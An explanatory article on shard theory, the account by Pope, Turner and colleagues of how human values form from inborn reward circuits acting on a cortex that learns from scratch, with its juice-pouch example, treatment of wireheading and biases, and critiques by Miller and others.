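# The shard theory of human values, and whether human values are learned from scratch

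## What shard theory is about, and the terms it needs

Shard theory is an account of where human values come from. Its central claim is that a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each of which switches on in particular circumstances. These influences build up during life, as simple inborn reward circuits act on a brain that begins mostly untrained. The theory uses "value" broadly, to include both caring about a friend and wanting a doughnut when passing a bakery. A shard is the set of influences that grew out of similar past rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI), gives the example of someone whose reward circuitry is set off by seeing a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke, so they come more readily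 the next time the friend is nearby.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, with Charles Foster and Logan Smith, set out the theory in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of essays on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. The series began in July, and the main statement of the theory followed in early September. *The heritability of human values* (2022), an early and long critique by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, describes Pope as a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University and Turner as a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI at the time.

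Both men came to the study of human values through the alignment problem, which *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Developers choose the data and rewards that train a system, but its motives form during training and are not written directly. The human genome is in a somewhat similar position. It can specify reward circuits and rules of learning, but not a woman's concern for her particular sister. Yet most people grow up caring about others, and humans are the only known general intelligence that reliably acquires human-compatible values. That is why one of the 2022 essays is titled *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview*, from the same year, presents the theory as a research programme on how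 a learner's history of rewards relates to the values it acquires, in both people and machines. The programme depends on the two kinds of learner being alike, so it needs a fairly definite account of how each of them learns.

### How a learning system improves

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are roughly analogous to the strengths of connections between neurons in a brain. Before training, programmers usually set the weights to random values, which is called random initialization. The network's outputs are useless at this point. Training then changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs improve by some measure.

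In self-supervised learning, a system is trained to predict parts of its data, and the data supply the right answers. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word in a text, and training adjusts its weights according to the word that actually came next. A brain could learn similarly by predicting what it will see and hear a moment later. A system that predicts well has acquired a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what is likely to follow. Nothing in the procedure so far makes the system prefer one outcome to another.

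Reinforcement learning adds the preference. The system acts, and a fixed rule called the reward function determines how much reward each event yields. A reward does not indicate which of the preceding steps deserved it, so the system needs some process of credit assignment to strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to the reward. Byrnes points out that the same learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on its rewards and data. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the system also uses its world model to consider a plan, estimates from past experience how rewarding the plan would be, and acts if the estimate is favourable. The learned part that makes these estimates is the value function.

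Reward in this sense is a signal inside the learner. A parent's praise is an outside event that some children find unpleasant, and it trains a child only to the extent that the child's brain responds to it with reward.

### The parts of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose work the main shard essays cite, divides the brain along these lines in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*. He groups the cortex, striatum and cerebellum as the learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, builds the world model and comes up with plans. The striatum, which lies deeper, learns to predict how well a plan will turn out. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is best known for helping to coordinate movement.

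Most of the remainder is the steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Byrnes compares their contents to the part of a company's software that handles specific requirements, such as which form to attach to a tax return from Texas. When the body is short of food, for instance, the steering subsystem produces hunger, begins to reward the cortex for getting food, and slows growth. It also has senses of its own. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a diving bird, and a circuit in the mouse's brainstem directly triggers running when the mouse detects one, so the mouse doesn't have to learn the response through attacks that might kill it.

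For shard theory, the main signal between the subsystems is reward. Byrnes thinks human and squirrel cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms and learn different things largely because their steering subsystems reward them for different things. Adam Marblestone, who reviews this work in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, writes that evolution built both a teacher and a learner into the same brain. An inborn drive of this sort is very different from a goal such as getting out of debt. No circuit in the hypothalamus represents debt, so that goal has to arise from inborn drives and learned concepts together. How the drives and concepts become connected is a hard question. Byrnes's answer involves learned predictors that he calls thought assessors.

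### Learning from scratch

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay Byrnes last revised in January 2026, defines what it means for most of the brain to begin untrained. A system learns from scratch if its outputs initially help the organism no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime. A randomly initialized network fits this definition, as do an empty flash drive and a memory system, which are useful only once they have stored something. Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. This learning can begin before birth, because a fetus can already learn from sounds and from its own movements.

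In a system that learns from scratch, genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age, so the system is not a blank slate. These inborn features can be of any complexity. Even fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand patches of cortex would satisfy the definition. Convolutional networks, which are used for image recognition, are similar. Their designers build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which makes some patterns much easier to learn than others, but the networks recognize nothing while their weights are still random. Shard theory's first assumption is that the cortex is "basically (locally) randomly initialized", where "locally" means that the fine connections are random although the broad plan of the wiring is inborn.

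Byrnes also does not mean to favour nurture over nature. The steering subsystem does not learn from scratch, and it can hold any number of inborn reactions. Moreover, learning from scratch need not mean learning from one's surroundings, which Byrnes illustrates with an imaginary songbird. The bird's brainstem can judge from birth how good a song sounds, but contains no instructions for singing one. The young bird makes noises at random. Its brainstem rewards those that come closer to the standard, and the learning subsystem strengthens the commands to the throat that produced them. After enough practice the bird sings well. Every healthy bird of the species would arrive at much the same song, even one that had never heard another bird. A naturalist would rightly call the song innate, even though each bird started with no ability to sing it.

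Real songbirds are more complicated than Byrnes's bird, which he presents as made up. Young birds listen to an older tutor, memorise its song and then practise thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out nearer to the remembered song or further from it. In Marblestone's account, the motive to copy is inborn, but much of the standard for judging the song comes from the tutor. Byrnes notes that he does not know how real birds' brains compute that judgement. His example shows only that "innate" and "learned from scratch" can both be true of one behaviour, so the fact that a behaviour appears in every member of a species does not by itself show that it was not learned.

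Finally, learning from scratch can be confused with plasticity, the brain's general capacity to change with experience. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive as it wins more fights. The circuit changes durably, but it is close to a counter, with perhaps a single adjustable quantity, and it was useful before the mouse had fought at all. A learning algorithm may adjust thousands or millions of quantities and would probably work better with more, whereas it hardly makes sense to make a counter bigger. The brainstem and hypothalamus can therefore be plastic without learning from scratch.

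One commenter on the essay, arguing from developmental neuroscience, doubted that the definition applies cleanly to brains. A programmer initializes a network at a definite moment and trains it afterwards, whereas in an embryo cells migrate and form connections while activity is already refining those connections, so no particular moment counts as the start. Byrnes proposed asking instead whether a program that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, could be one that learns from scratch. The commenter largely accepted this but maintained that evolution has given the cortex some shortcuts. Byrnes's test lets the concept apply to brains, but makes it harder to check against any single observation of a newborn animal.

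### The cortex and the values

Pope, Turner and Byrnes accept the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. But they deny that people's values come from experience alone, with no influence from genes, because the circuits that produce reward are inborn.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes endorses two beliefs that people often take to be contradictory. The first is that genes predict people's personalities to a significant degree. The second is that goals and preferences develop through reinforcement learning, with a world model and a value function that both start out random. He thinks the second naturally leads to the first, because reward functions differ from person to person for genetic reasons, and over the years people settle into the ways of living and thinking that their own reward functions favour.

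In a comment on Miller's critique, Byrnes makes the point with everyday examples. He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and could name some five thousand more things. Nobody thinks he has a gene for each. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for chocolate, and a first kiss beside the river would have made him a little fonder of it. He would call these likings "desires", and has complained repeatedly that Pope and Turner call them "values". The word matters because a reader who takes "values" to mean broad and lasting traits, such as religiousness or a taste for authority, will think the claim is much stronger than the one about chocolate.

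Miller read shard theory as a relatively blank-slate view. Pope replied that this surprised him, that he and Turner should have been clearer, and that the theory is mostly about the mechanisms by which genes can influence values, which leaves room for a good deal of influence. Miller then distinguished two kinds of blank-slate theorist. A *mechanistic* one assumes little inborn machinery. A *functional* one may accept some, but makes no use of which problems it evolved to solve for our ancestors or how its design solves them. Miller thought the functional criticism fitted shard theory better. Pointing to inborn reward circuits answers the mechanistic criticism but not the functional one, because Pope and Turner reason from what genes can build and seldom from what selection would have favoured.

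Critics can dispute two parts of the theory. Some deny that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes includes in this group the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains many evolved modules, and researchers who describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that makes the cortex useful from the outset. Others may accept that the cortex learns from scratch but object that the inborn part is far richer than Pope and Turner suggest when they call it "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". Byrnes partly agrees. He would not have chosen the word "crude", and guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

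### Nativists and empiricists

Behind this debate is an old philosophical dispute about whether any knowledge is inborn. Plato, and later Descartes and Leibniz, held that some is, a view called nativism. Locke and Hume held that all knowledge comes from experience. Early nativists had trouble explaining how inborn knowledge got into the mind, and appealed to a life before birth or to God. Darwin gave later nativists a better explanation, that it evolved through natural selection and is inherited.

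The modern disagreement is narrower than the old one. According to Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, empiricists agree that the basic mechanisms of learning are inborn, since nobody could learn anything without them, but think these mechanisms are few and general. Nativists, Carruthers among them, think there are many, each specialized for a domain such as language or other people's minds, and that some have information about the domain built in. Byrnes's definition does not by itself commit anyone to empiricism, because fifty thousand specialized learning algorithms would satisfy it, and many nativists might accept that picture too. His view of the cortex looks empiricist because he also believes that all its regions run more or less the same algorithm. Most nativists could accept his view of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks contain inborn fears and social drives.

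The two camps sometimes mean different things by learning. Carruthers's example of a specialized mechanism is navigation in the Saharan desert ant, which wanders over featureless ground until it finds food and then heads almost straight home. The ant keeps a running tally of its direction, using the sun, and its distance, using a rough count of its steps. Carruthers calls this a learning system because the ant finds out something new on every trip. By Byrnes's criteria, the tally has more in common with the mouse's record of fights won, because it consists of a couple of adjustable quantities in a circuit that works from the start.

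Carruthers also warns that "innate", which he uses to mean only "unlearned", does not mean "unalterable". Humans dislike bitter tastes from birth but can come to enjoy them.

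## A baby and a juice pouch: how shard theory says a value forms

In the main essay of their series, Pope and colleagues explain how a value forms by following a baby who comes to like apple juice. Pope and Turner leave out hedges to keep the story short, but they call it "highly specific mechanistic speculation". The story rests on three assumptions about the brain.

The first assumption is Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch. Pope and Turner infer from it that genes cannot attach a motive directly to a learned concept such as juice, because the genome does not determine where in the cortex the concept will end up.

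The second assumption is that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning that it constantly predicts its own next inputs. These predictions range from whether a cell in the visual cortex will detect an edge to whether the person is about to recognise a friend. In June 2023, Pope told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the brain predicts over several timescales at once and that it also predicts the state of the body, such as whether the person will soon fall ill.

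The third assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning, so that rewarded thoughts become more likely in similar contexts. Pope and Turner do not commit to a particular algorithm. They suspect that the inborn algorithm is crude and that people get better at assigning credit as they grow up.

A circuit in the cortex has no direct contact with the outside world. Whether it fires depends on signals from other circuits, so the context that switches on a shard is a mental one, made up of what the person perceives, remembers and thinks at that moment.

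### From a taste to a plan

Suppose that genes build a reward circuit with two inputs, one from the taste buds and one that registers the body's need for food. The circuit fires when the baby tastes sugar while hungry. One day she happens to pick up a juice pouch within reach and takes a sip. The circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that produced the movement. After some repetition, her arm moves by reflex towards a juice pouch in the centre of her view. Juice behind her does not affect what she does, because nothing in her brain yet represents things she cannot see.

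Meanwhile, the baby is building a world model through self-supervised learning, and she begins to represent the room as containing juice that is out of sight. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward follows both steps, so it strengthens the grab and also the tendency to turn when she believes the juice is behind her. Her liking for juice, which began as a response to a patch of colour, now depends on a belief about where the juice is. Pope and Turner think most human values are about the world in this way, and they infer that babies have no recognisable values until they have at least a rough world model.

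Planning develops from the same parts. The baby has already learned to predict the effects of her own movements, since those effects are part of what she sees and feels next. A heuristic such as "if this movement will bring a juice pouch into view, make it" only has to connect that prediction to the grab she already knows. When it leads to juice, reward strengthens it too. Pope and Turner think human planning generally works this way, by extending whichever partial plan currently looks best, and is less like the way some game-playing programs sample a wide range of possible futures.

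The baby's juice shard is made up of all the computations that grew out of her rewards for drinking juice. Its separate pieces, such as the grabbing reflex or the turn, are subshards. Subshards of the same shard can steer a person toward different things. One part of an adult's family shard may steer him toward futures in which the family is happy, while another steers him toward decisions that would make his mother proud.

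The baby has other shards as well, perhaps one that draws her towards a friendly adult. If she kept turning between the juice and the adult, she would get neither, and Pope and Turner suggest that repeated small penalties train this dithering away. Something has to combine the competing influences into a single plan, and they describe this as "bidding". An active juice shard makes her more likely to choose plans that her world model predicts will lead to juice, and may make her less likely to choose plans that won't. "Bidding" describes this effect on decisions, and Pope and Turner don't identify a mechanism in the brain that adds up the bids.

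It is also unclear how agent-like a shard can become. Pope and Turner deny that shards are little people with their own world models, and estimate that most pursue goals only as a thermostat or a bacterium does. Udell goes further, describing an adult's large shards as clever enough to scheme against each other. Pope and colleagues suggest that negotiation between shards might explain akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether the same shard could both propose plans and judge them, Pope declined to choose because he had no evidence favouring either answer.

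### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. They use about the simplest rule that fits the story:

change in strength = learning rate × reward × activity

The learning rate is 0.1, and the reward is 1 each time the hungry baby tastes juice. Activity measures, from 0 to 1, how much a heuristic was contributing shortly before the reward. The baby drinks ten times, and four of those times she has to turn round first. Turning comes earlier than grabbing, so its activity has faded to 0.5 by the time she tastes the juice. All three heuristics in the table start with a strength of 0.2, including one that a real baby probably wouldn't have.

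| Heuristic | Activity before the reward | Change over ten drinks | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the juice in front of me | 1 in all ten | 10 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Turn to where the juice is | 0.5 in four, 0 in six | 4 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Do whatever triggers reward | 0 in all ten | 0 | 0.2 |

The policy "do whatever triggers reward" would have led the baby to all ten drinks. But it was not running, so the learning rule multiplies the reward by zero and the policy's strength never changes.

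The result depends heavily on that zero. Suppose an older child has the thought "sweet things feel good, so I'll get one", and it is fully active before five of the ten drinks. Its strength then rises by 0.5 to 0.7, well above the strength of turning round. So the arithmetic allows a desire for reward to form. It favours whichever computations are already active when the rewards arrive, so Pope and Turner emphasise the order in which a brain acquires its concepts. A baby has a concept of juice long before she has one of reward. They add in a footnote that "hedonic" shards can form too, which would partly explain why people seem to value rewarding experiences for their own sake. They think even self-declared hedonists also have substantial values about the world outside their heads.

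Real credit assignment is bound to be less precise than in the table. Udell imagines a version that strengthens every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds and was not running just before. This would strengthen random twitches along with the grab. Over time the twitches gain little, because they come before bad outcomes about as often as good ones, while anything that regularly helps the baby get sweets becomes slightly stronger each time. Udell therefore expects a simple learner to acquire many values, one for almost every feature of its surroundings that it can represent and that correlates with reward.

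### Why most people would refuse the wire

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward signal directly instead of pursuing what normally causes it. An adult who likes juice can consider having a wire put into her brain to stimulate the sugar circuit. Her world model may correctly predict that the wire would produce more reward than any amount of juice. But her juice shard bids for plans according to how much juice they lead to, and she would drink less juice with the wire. The shard therefore bids against the wire, as do her shards for friends, work and everything else she would neglect.

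Pope and Turner extend the argument to changes in a person's values. Someone offered a pill that would make him 10% more comfortable with murder would refuse it, because he judges the resulting future by his current values, and that future contains more murder. Udell explains in the same way why most people avoid heroin. They know it would strongly activate their reward circuits, but they foresee that a stronger craving would push out the other things they care about.

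This explanation covers people who consider the wire before trying it, but the theory predicts something quite different once the reward has arrived. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), a review by a recent graduate in cognitive science, describes experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate an electrode in a part of the brain called the septum. The rats pressed until they were exhausted, and ignored food and water even when they were close to death. The tendency to press the lever was fully active before every burst of reward, so it kept getting stronger. Shard theory thus gives a reason why a person would turn down the wire, but no reason to expect him to give it up after trying it, and addiction is consistent with both points.

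An agent with a single fixed goal of drinking as much juice as possible would also refuse the wire for the same reason, so refusal is not unique to creatures with shards. Shard theory adds an account of how a circuit that detects only sugar could produce a creature that cares about juice.

One objection is that the brain learns to predict reward, so the concept is available to it. A commenter under the 2024 review, who had spent 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience focusing on the reward system, thinks that a learner with a good enough predictor, and the capacity to reflect on it, is likely to work out what reward is and make it the goal. Turner has argued, in an essay on AI training, that trained systems do not end up pursuing reward. Pope's answer on AXRP is that a predictor in the brain scores a thought, and the score shapes what the person thinks next, but the person does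 not want a high score. Few people would choose brain surgery that left them convinced that all was well with the world. The commenter's point still limits the argument, because it concerns what people do as they come to understand their own motives better, and the baby in the juice story has no such understanding.

### Children in ponds, sweets and 505 dollars

If shards are strongest in contexts like those they grew in, people should want different things in different circumstances. Pope and Turner use this to explain several well-known inconsistencies in human behaviour.

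The moral philosopher Peter Singer asks what people would do if they came across a drowning child and could save it by ruining their shoes. Most would presumably save the child, but few of them give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suppose that people are born with a tendency to look at things that have large eyes, and with a crude smile detector that triggers reward. Over the years, a person gets reward from comforting children and making them happy, nearly always face to face. The resulting shard is most active when a child is in view, less active when the person only knows that a particular child is in danger, and weaker still at the thought that people are suffering somewhere. Pope and Turner think this also explains why the amount people will pay to protect children rises much more slowly than the number of children at risk, since a shard formed through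 encounters with one child at a time would not necessarily respond in proportion to numbers.

A reader objected that this leaves out people's ability to think. Someone who sees a vandal destroying a friend's paintings needs no history of rewards involving damaged paintings to be upset at once, because he understands what the loss means to her. The theory can allow for this, because a friendship shard that uses the world model would react to a predicted harm. But a potential donor also understands that the distant child is in danger. To explain why people respond differently to the two children, the theory has to specify how much seeing a child adds to the effect of knowing the child is in danger, and the essay gives no measure of that. Its evidence that most people would save the drowning child is also informal, since a brief search by its authors found no study showing this.

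Shard theory's explanation of temptation is more distinctive. A person may take a longer route through a supermarket to avoid the aisle with the sweets. According to shard theory, his sweet shard is most active when sweets are in view, so the shards that can plan ahead keep him out of the aisle to prevent it from influencing his decision at full strength. If he instead attached one fixed value to sweets and another to his health, walking past the sweets would make no difference to whether he bought them. Pope gives the example of hiding the Oreos from oneself.

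Hunger has a similar effect. Adults who have just eaten tend to choose fruit for a later snack, even when they know they will want a candy bar by then. Pope and Turner think hunger controls which food-related shards are active, so these people choose fruit because their craving is mostly switched off at the time, rather than because they have misjudged what they will want later.

Choices about money show the same sort of inconsistency, and we can compare them with an exact standard. Offered 500 dollars today or 505 tomorrow, people tend to take the 500. Offered 500 dollars in 365 days or 505 in 366 days, they tend to wait for the 505. In the standard economic model, each day of delay multiplies the value a person places on money by a constant factor *d*. He prefers 505 dollars tomorrow if 505 × *d* is greater than 500, which means that *d* is above about 0.990. Moving both payments a year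 into the future multiplies both sides by *d* to the power of 365. The larger side stays larger, so he should make the same choice both times, however patient he is.

Pope and Turner suggest that an immediate opportunity activates different shards from a distant one, because the person has a different history of rewards with each. If so, he may not be applying any discount rate at all, and an AI system that assumed a discount rate when inferring his preferences would get them wrong. They admit that a full account must explain why the two contexts activate different shards, and that they have no satisfying explanation. Without one, their account of the 505 dollars mostly redescribes the inconsistency.

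They had more trouble explaining the sunk cost fallacy, a reluctance to abandon a course of action after investing in it. They report that, while writing the essay, they found a study of pigeons in which the results of one condition in the fourth experiment seem to contradict their explanation. They also say that they may have applied the theory incorrectly, and that the literature on biases is too large and varied for any single theory to fit all of it. Both points are reasonable, but a theory's predictions are not yet very definite if the people who devised it cannot tell whether a result contradicts it.

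### Could anything show that it is wrong?

Pope and Turner anticipated the complaint that shard theory can explain anything. They consider a made-up claim that people become timid and easier to sell things to when surrounded by tall sunflowers. Most people's experiences with sunflowers are pleasant, and no past rewards would have strengthened timidity near them, so the theory implies that no such effect exists. One reader replied that sunflowers resemble many other things, such as calm countryside far from school or work, and that an ingenious shard theorist could use those to explain the timidity. Pope and Turner asked exactly how such a history would produce timidity.

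That is the right question, but it is hard to answer for any real person, because nobody has a record of that person's past rewards. It also helps the theory that everyone already knew the sunflower claim was false. Pope acknowledged on AXRP that most of the theory's successes are retrodictions, meaning they explain facts people already knew. In Milgram's obedience experiments, for example, many participants followed instructions to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Shard theory attributes this to habits of obedience that people formed around parents and teachers, and that an official-looking laboratory brings out. Pope and Turner do not claim they could have predicted how many participants would obey.

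When another reader asked for falsifiable predictions, the authors replied that the best way to refute the theory is to disprove its assumptions. If the brain turned out not to do reinforcement learning, the reasoning would fail. If evolution had equipped the mind with many specialised modules, shards would probably account for only a small part of human values. The authors said that the theory as a whole is difficult to test by experiment because a person's shards depend so closely on their history, and people do have a wide range of values.

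A reader suggested something closer to a test. If waiting for a larger payment depends on past rewards for waiting, people who grew up with adults who kept their promises should be more willing to wait for the 505 dollars. Some researchers have given a similar explanation of the marshmallow experiment, in which children choose between one marshmallow now and two later. But a child with no shards would also eat the first marshmallow if she calculated that unreliable adults might never bring the second. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need someone who has learned something new but has not yet been rewarded differently. The same reader imagined a woman who knows that she will no longer enjoy cake after surgery on her mouth. If she has a cake shard, she should still feel tempted until cake has disappointed her a few times.

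An experiment on rats that Pope described on AXRP doesn't fit the juice example. Researchers sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats disliked it and learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a substance that imitates the effects of severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although it had only ever given them an unpleasant taste. Under the rule in the worked example, each spray would have made them less likely to approach it. Pope accepts that simple reward learning doesn't explain the result. He follows Byrnes in thinking that the brain has an inborn predictor for the taste of salt, that this predictor learns what in the rat's surroundings goes with that taste, and that other inborn circuits can use it when the body needs salt. It makes sense for evolution to have built this, since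 a rat that had to discover a cure for salt deprivation by trial and error might die first. It also means that in at least one case an inborn circuit can change what an animal wants without any new reward, which the juice example doesn't account for.

Udell raised a puzzle about human learning, and thought that puzzles of this sort might well falsify shard theory. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they get older, sometimes by realising long after an event what they did wrong. But if inborn circuits assign the credit, a better understanding in the cortex should not make those circuits better at assigning it. He considered whether people learn to direct their own attention, and so influence which thoughts get reinforced, but he regarded this as underexplained. The essay assumes that people progress to smarter credit assignment but does not explain where this ability comes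 from. A reader also asked how simple reward circuits could make someone jealous when a partner laughs at another person's jokes. The authors' reply began "I don't know", followed by some speculation about imitation and about bad experiences of ending up alone.

### How much of it is new?

A reviewer who posted under the main essay found most of the theory's claims at least approximately true, but almost none of the true ones original. The reviewer traced the true claims mainly to earlier work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a machine for predicting its inputs, and to models of the mind as a collection of agents. The new claims, such as the one about genes and learned concepts, seemed mostly confused to the reviewer. The new vocabulary also made it harder for AI safety researchers to find the existing literature, and for people who knew that literature to contribute.

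Another reader cited the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's description of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate regions of its brain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or building a nest, and send the striatum signals that Guyenet calls bids. The striatum lets the strongest bid through and suppresses the rest. The reader took this as support for shard theory, which it is to some extent, although it also shows that neuroscientists had the idea of bidding first. A different reader compared the theory to the economist Douglas Bernheim's view that people work out their preferences afresh each time they choose, with weights that vary with the circumstances. The authors replied that there are real similarities, but that their theory isn't a rediscovery of Bernheim's because it concerns the learning process in the brain that would produce such preferences.

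CHAI itself had presented the theory as starting from predictive processing and reinforcement learning, but that does not settle whether combining them adds anything. One reader observed that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, also learns by prediction and reward, and that the network it uses to evaluate positions already depends on context. This raises the question of what is gained by calling parts of such a network shards. The authors' best answer comes from a different exchange, in which they rejected the idea that shards predict reward. Past rewards shaped the cake shard, but the shard influences whether a person eats cake. This is a substantive claim about what the learned parts of a brain do, and the explanation of wireheading depends on it.

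Turner later wrote that he had stopped before getting past the introductory material. He had burned out, partly because people kept telling him that everyone already knew his ideas, or that they had invented them long ago, though they did not seem to him to have understood them. He also felt that further theory mattered less before he had confirmed some of his basic suspicions by experiment.

### Plans, principles and other people

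In the juice story, values form from the bottom up, starting with a taste and a reflex. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* argues that this describes one kind of learning, conditioning, and neglects how conscious goals control behaviour. It describes two brain networks that direct attention. The salience network selects whatever stands out, including things that have brought rewards in the past. The dorsal attention system directs attention according to the person's goals, for example to a lecture, but the salience network can interrupt it if the person smells smoke.

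Some of the evidence in the review fits shard theory well. In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, participants searched for circles of particular colours, and some colours earned them money. Those colours later caught their attention more quickly, and the effect was larger in people who released more dopamine. But a person on a diet can also notice a juice pouch, start to reach for it, and stop because she remembers the diet or because the juice belongs to a colleague. The review does not claim that plans like these usually override the impulse, and it points out that if they did, nobody would struggle with a diet. The difficulty people have with diets counts against one of the main theses Lawrence Chan lists for shard theory, that the shards most capable of planning will eventually take control of the rest.

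Filan had raised a similar problem with Pope a year earlier, on AXRP. Pope had suggested that quick, sensory influences usually determine what people eat, and that hardly anyone picks an apple by asking what sort of person they want to be. Filan answered that he is a vegan who finds meat tasty but rejects dishes on a menu on principle. Pope said that this was unusual but that the theory allows for it, because people tend to learn a preference for consistency in their beliefs, which can extend their concern for other people to animals. Shards can also respond to thoughts and influence them. For example, someone might have a shard that activates when she notices herself thinking rudely and steers her towards a kinder thought, without any visible reward.

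Counting a moral principle as a shard, along with a baby's reach for a pouch, answers the charge that shard theory can only describe reflexes. But the broader the term becomes, the harder it is to find a behaviour that would not count. The neuroscientist who commented on the 2024 review thinks the two cases differ in kind. He thinks people choose explicit goals by a process separate from the one that forms habits, and that predictions about outcomes pass through consciousness, where they are available to every competing motive. Pope thinks that self-supervised and reinforcement learning, applied to thoughts as well as actions, underlie both.

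Pope and Turner list several things that their essay leaves out and that they intended to cover in later ones. People revise their moral views by reflection, often without any outside event to reward them. They take on values from their culture and by imitating others. Things that regularly come before a reward can also become rewarding themselves, as when a dog trainer makes a sound before each treat until the dog finds the sound itself rewarding. This last process is a familiar part of reinforcement learning and fits easily into the juice story. Imitation and culture are a larger gap. Babies start to copy other people very early, and the 2024 review argues that most of the concepts behind a person's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. One reader who agreed with much of shard theory went further, and argued that people learn most of their values through language,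 with inborn drives making the words motivating. A child who hears that stealing is wrong may well get some reward for agreeing, but she does not have to steal anything first, whereas the baby had to taste the juice before valuing it.

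## Fear of death: can genes attach a motive to a learned concept?

In the juice story, genes build a circuit that responds to the taste of sugar, but no inborn circuit responds to the idea of juice. Turner explained why in July 2022, before the main essay appeared, using the fear of death as his example. Evolution would presumably have favoured people who felt afraid at the thought of dying. Turner argued that genes cannot produce this fear directly, because they cannot specify which brain activity is a thought about death.

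He started from a similar problem in AI. Suppose programmers want an AI system to value trees, and they expect it to learn a concept of a tree much like ours. They could try to write a reward function that counts the trees represented in the system's world model. But before training, the system has no concept of a tree, and nobody can predict which parts of the network will come to encode one. The same problem applies to the genome, which specifies the brain's inborn circuits before the brain has learned anything.

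The argument about death has five steps:

1. People are not born with a concept of death. They learn it, and the cortex stores it.
2. The fine connections of the cortex start out random, so the neurons that will encode the concept differ from person to person, and the genome contains no information about which they will be.
3. An inborn circuit that punished thoughts of death would need a connection to those particular neurons.
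4. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and stays silent otherwise.
5. If people do fear death as an idea, the fear must arise in some less direct way.

Turner calls the obstacle information inaccessibility. Researchers disagree about how much of the cortex is random at birth, but he thinks learned concepts could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex does not learn entirely from scratch.

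Byrnes makes the same point with made-up neuron numbers. To wire in a fear of death, genes would have to specify that the concept will involve, say, neurons 89,642 and 976,387 of the temporal lobe (a part of the cortex at the side of the head), and then connect those neurons to the hypothalamus. He accepts that most people may store the concept in the same part of the lobe, perhaps to within a millimetre, but doubts that they use the same neurons. Some cultures may have two concepts of death, and small children have none.

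By contrast, the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place before any learning happens. Turner calls this a fixed neural address. Genes could connect these cells to a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers reward, and he has no objection to inborn circuits of that kind. He rules out inborn circuits that detect whether a person is *thinking* about her family, cheating on her partner or gaining power. He also rules out an inborn detector for sunk costs, so he thinks biases need some other explanation too.

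Yet most people do end up caring about their families. Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

- The genome has overcome information inaccessibility, and AI developers could overcome it too.
- The genome has overcome it in a way that developers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly address most of the concepts that matter to people, and their values arise by other means.

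He favoured the third, and thought that either the first or the third would be very important news for AI alignment. If the third is right, rewards based on crude sensory signals are enough to produce people who care about dogs, food and family, and developers might guide an AI system's values without first locating its concepts. One reader cautioned that the developers of a powerful AI system would want a better guarantee than evolution needs, since a method that fails in some people can still evolve as long as enough people have children.

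### Miller's objection

Miller thought the argument misunderstood evolution. Genetic variants produce slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work better spread. This process can eventually produce extremely complex traits without the genome ever having to "scan" a finished trait and work out how to build it. If genes could build only what they could scan, Miller wrote, there would be no spines, hearts or retinas. He called Turner's reasoning an argument from a failure of imagination, since the steps by which genes build even a finger are too complicated for people to follow.

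Pope replied, as he did to the blank-slate charge, that the claim only limits the mechanisms by which genes can influence values. He compared it to using chemistry to narrow down how cells work, given that they obviously do.

This reply addresses the comparison to the heart, whose chambers and vessels develop in much the same place in every embryo. The genes that shape one part can therefore rely on where the others will be, but genes may not be able to rely on the position of a concept that a child acquires years later. Another reader contrasted the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the desire for dollar bills, which can develop only through long interaction with the world. Evolution can favour people with either trait, but it has to produce the two in very different ways.

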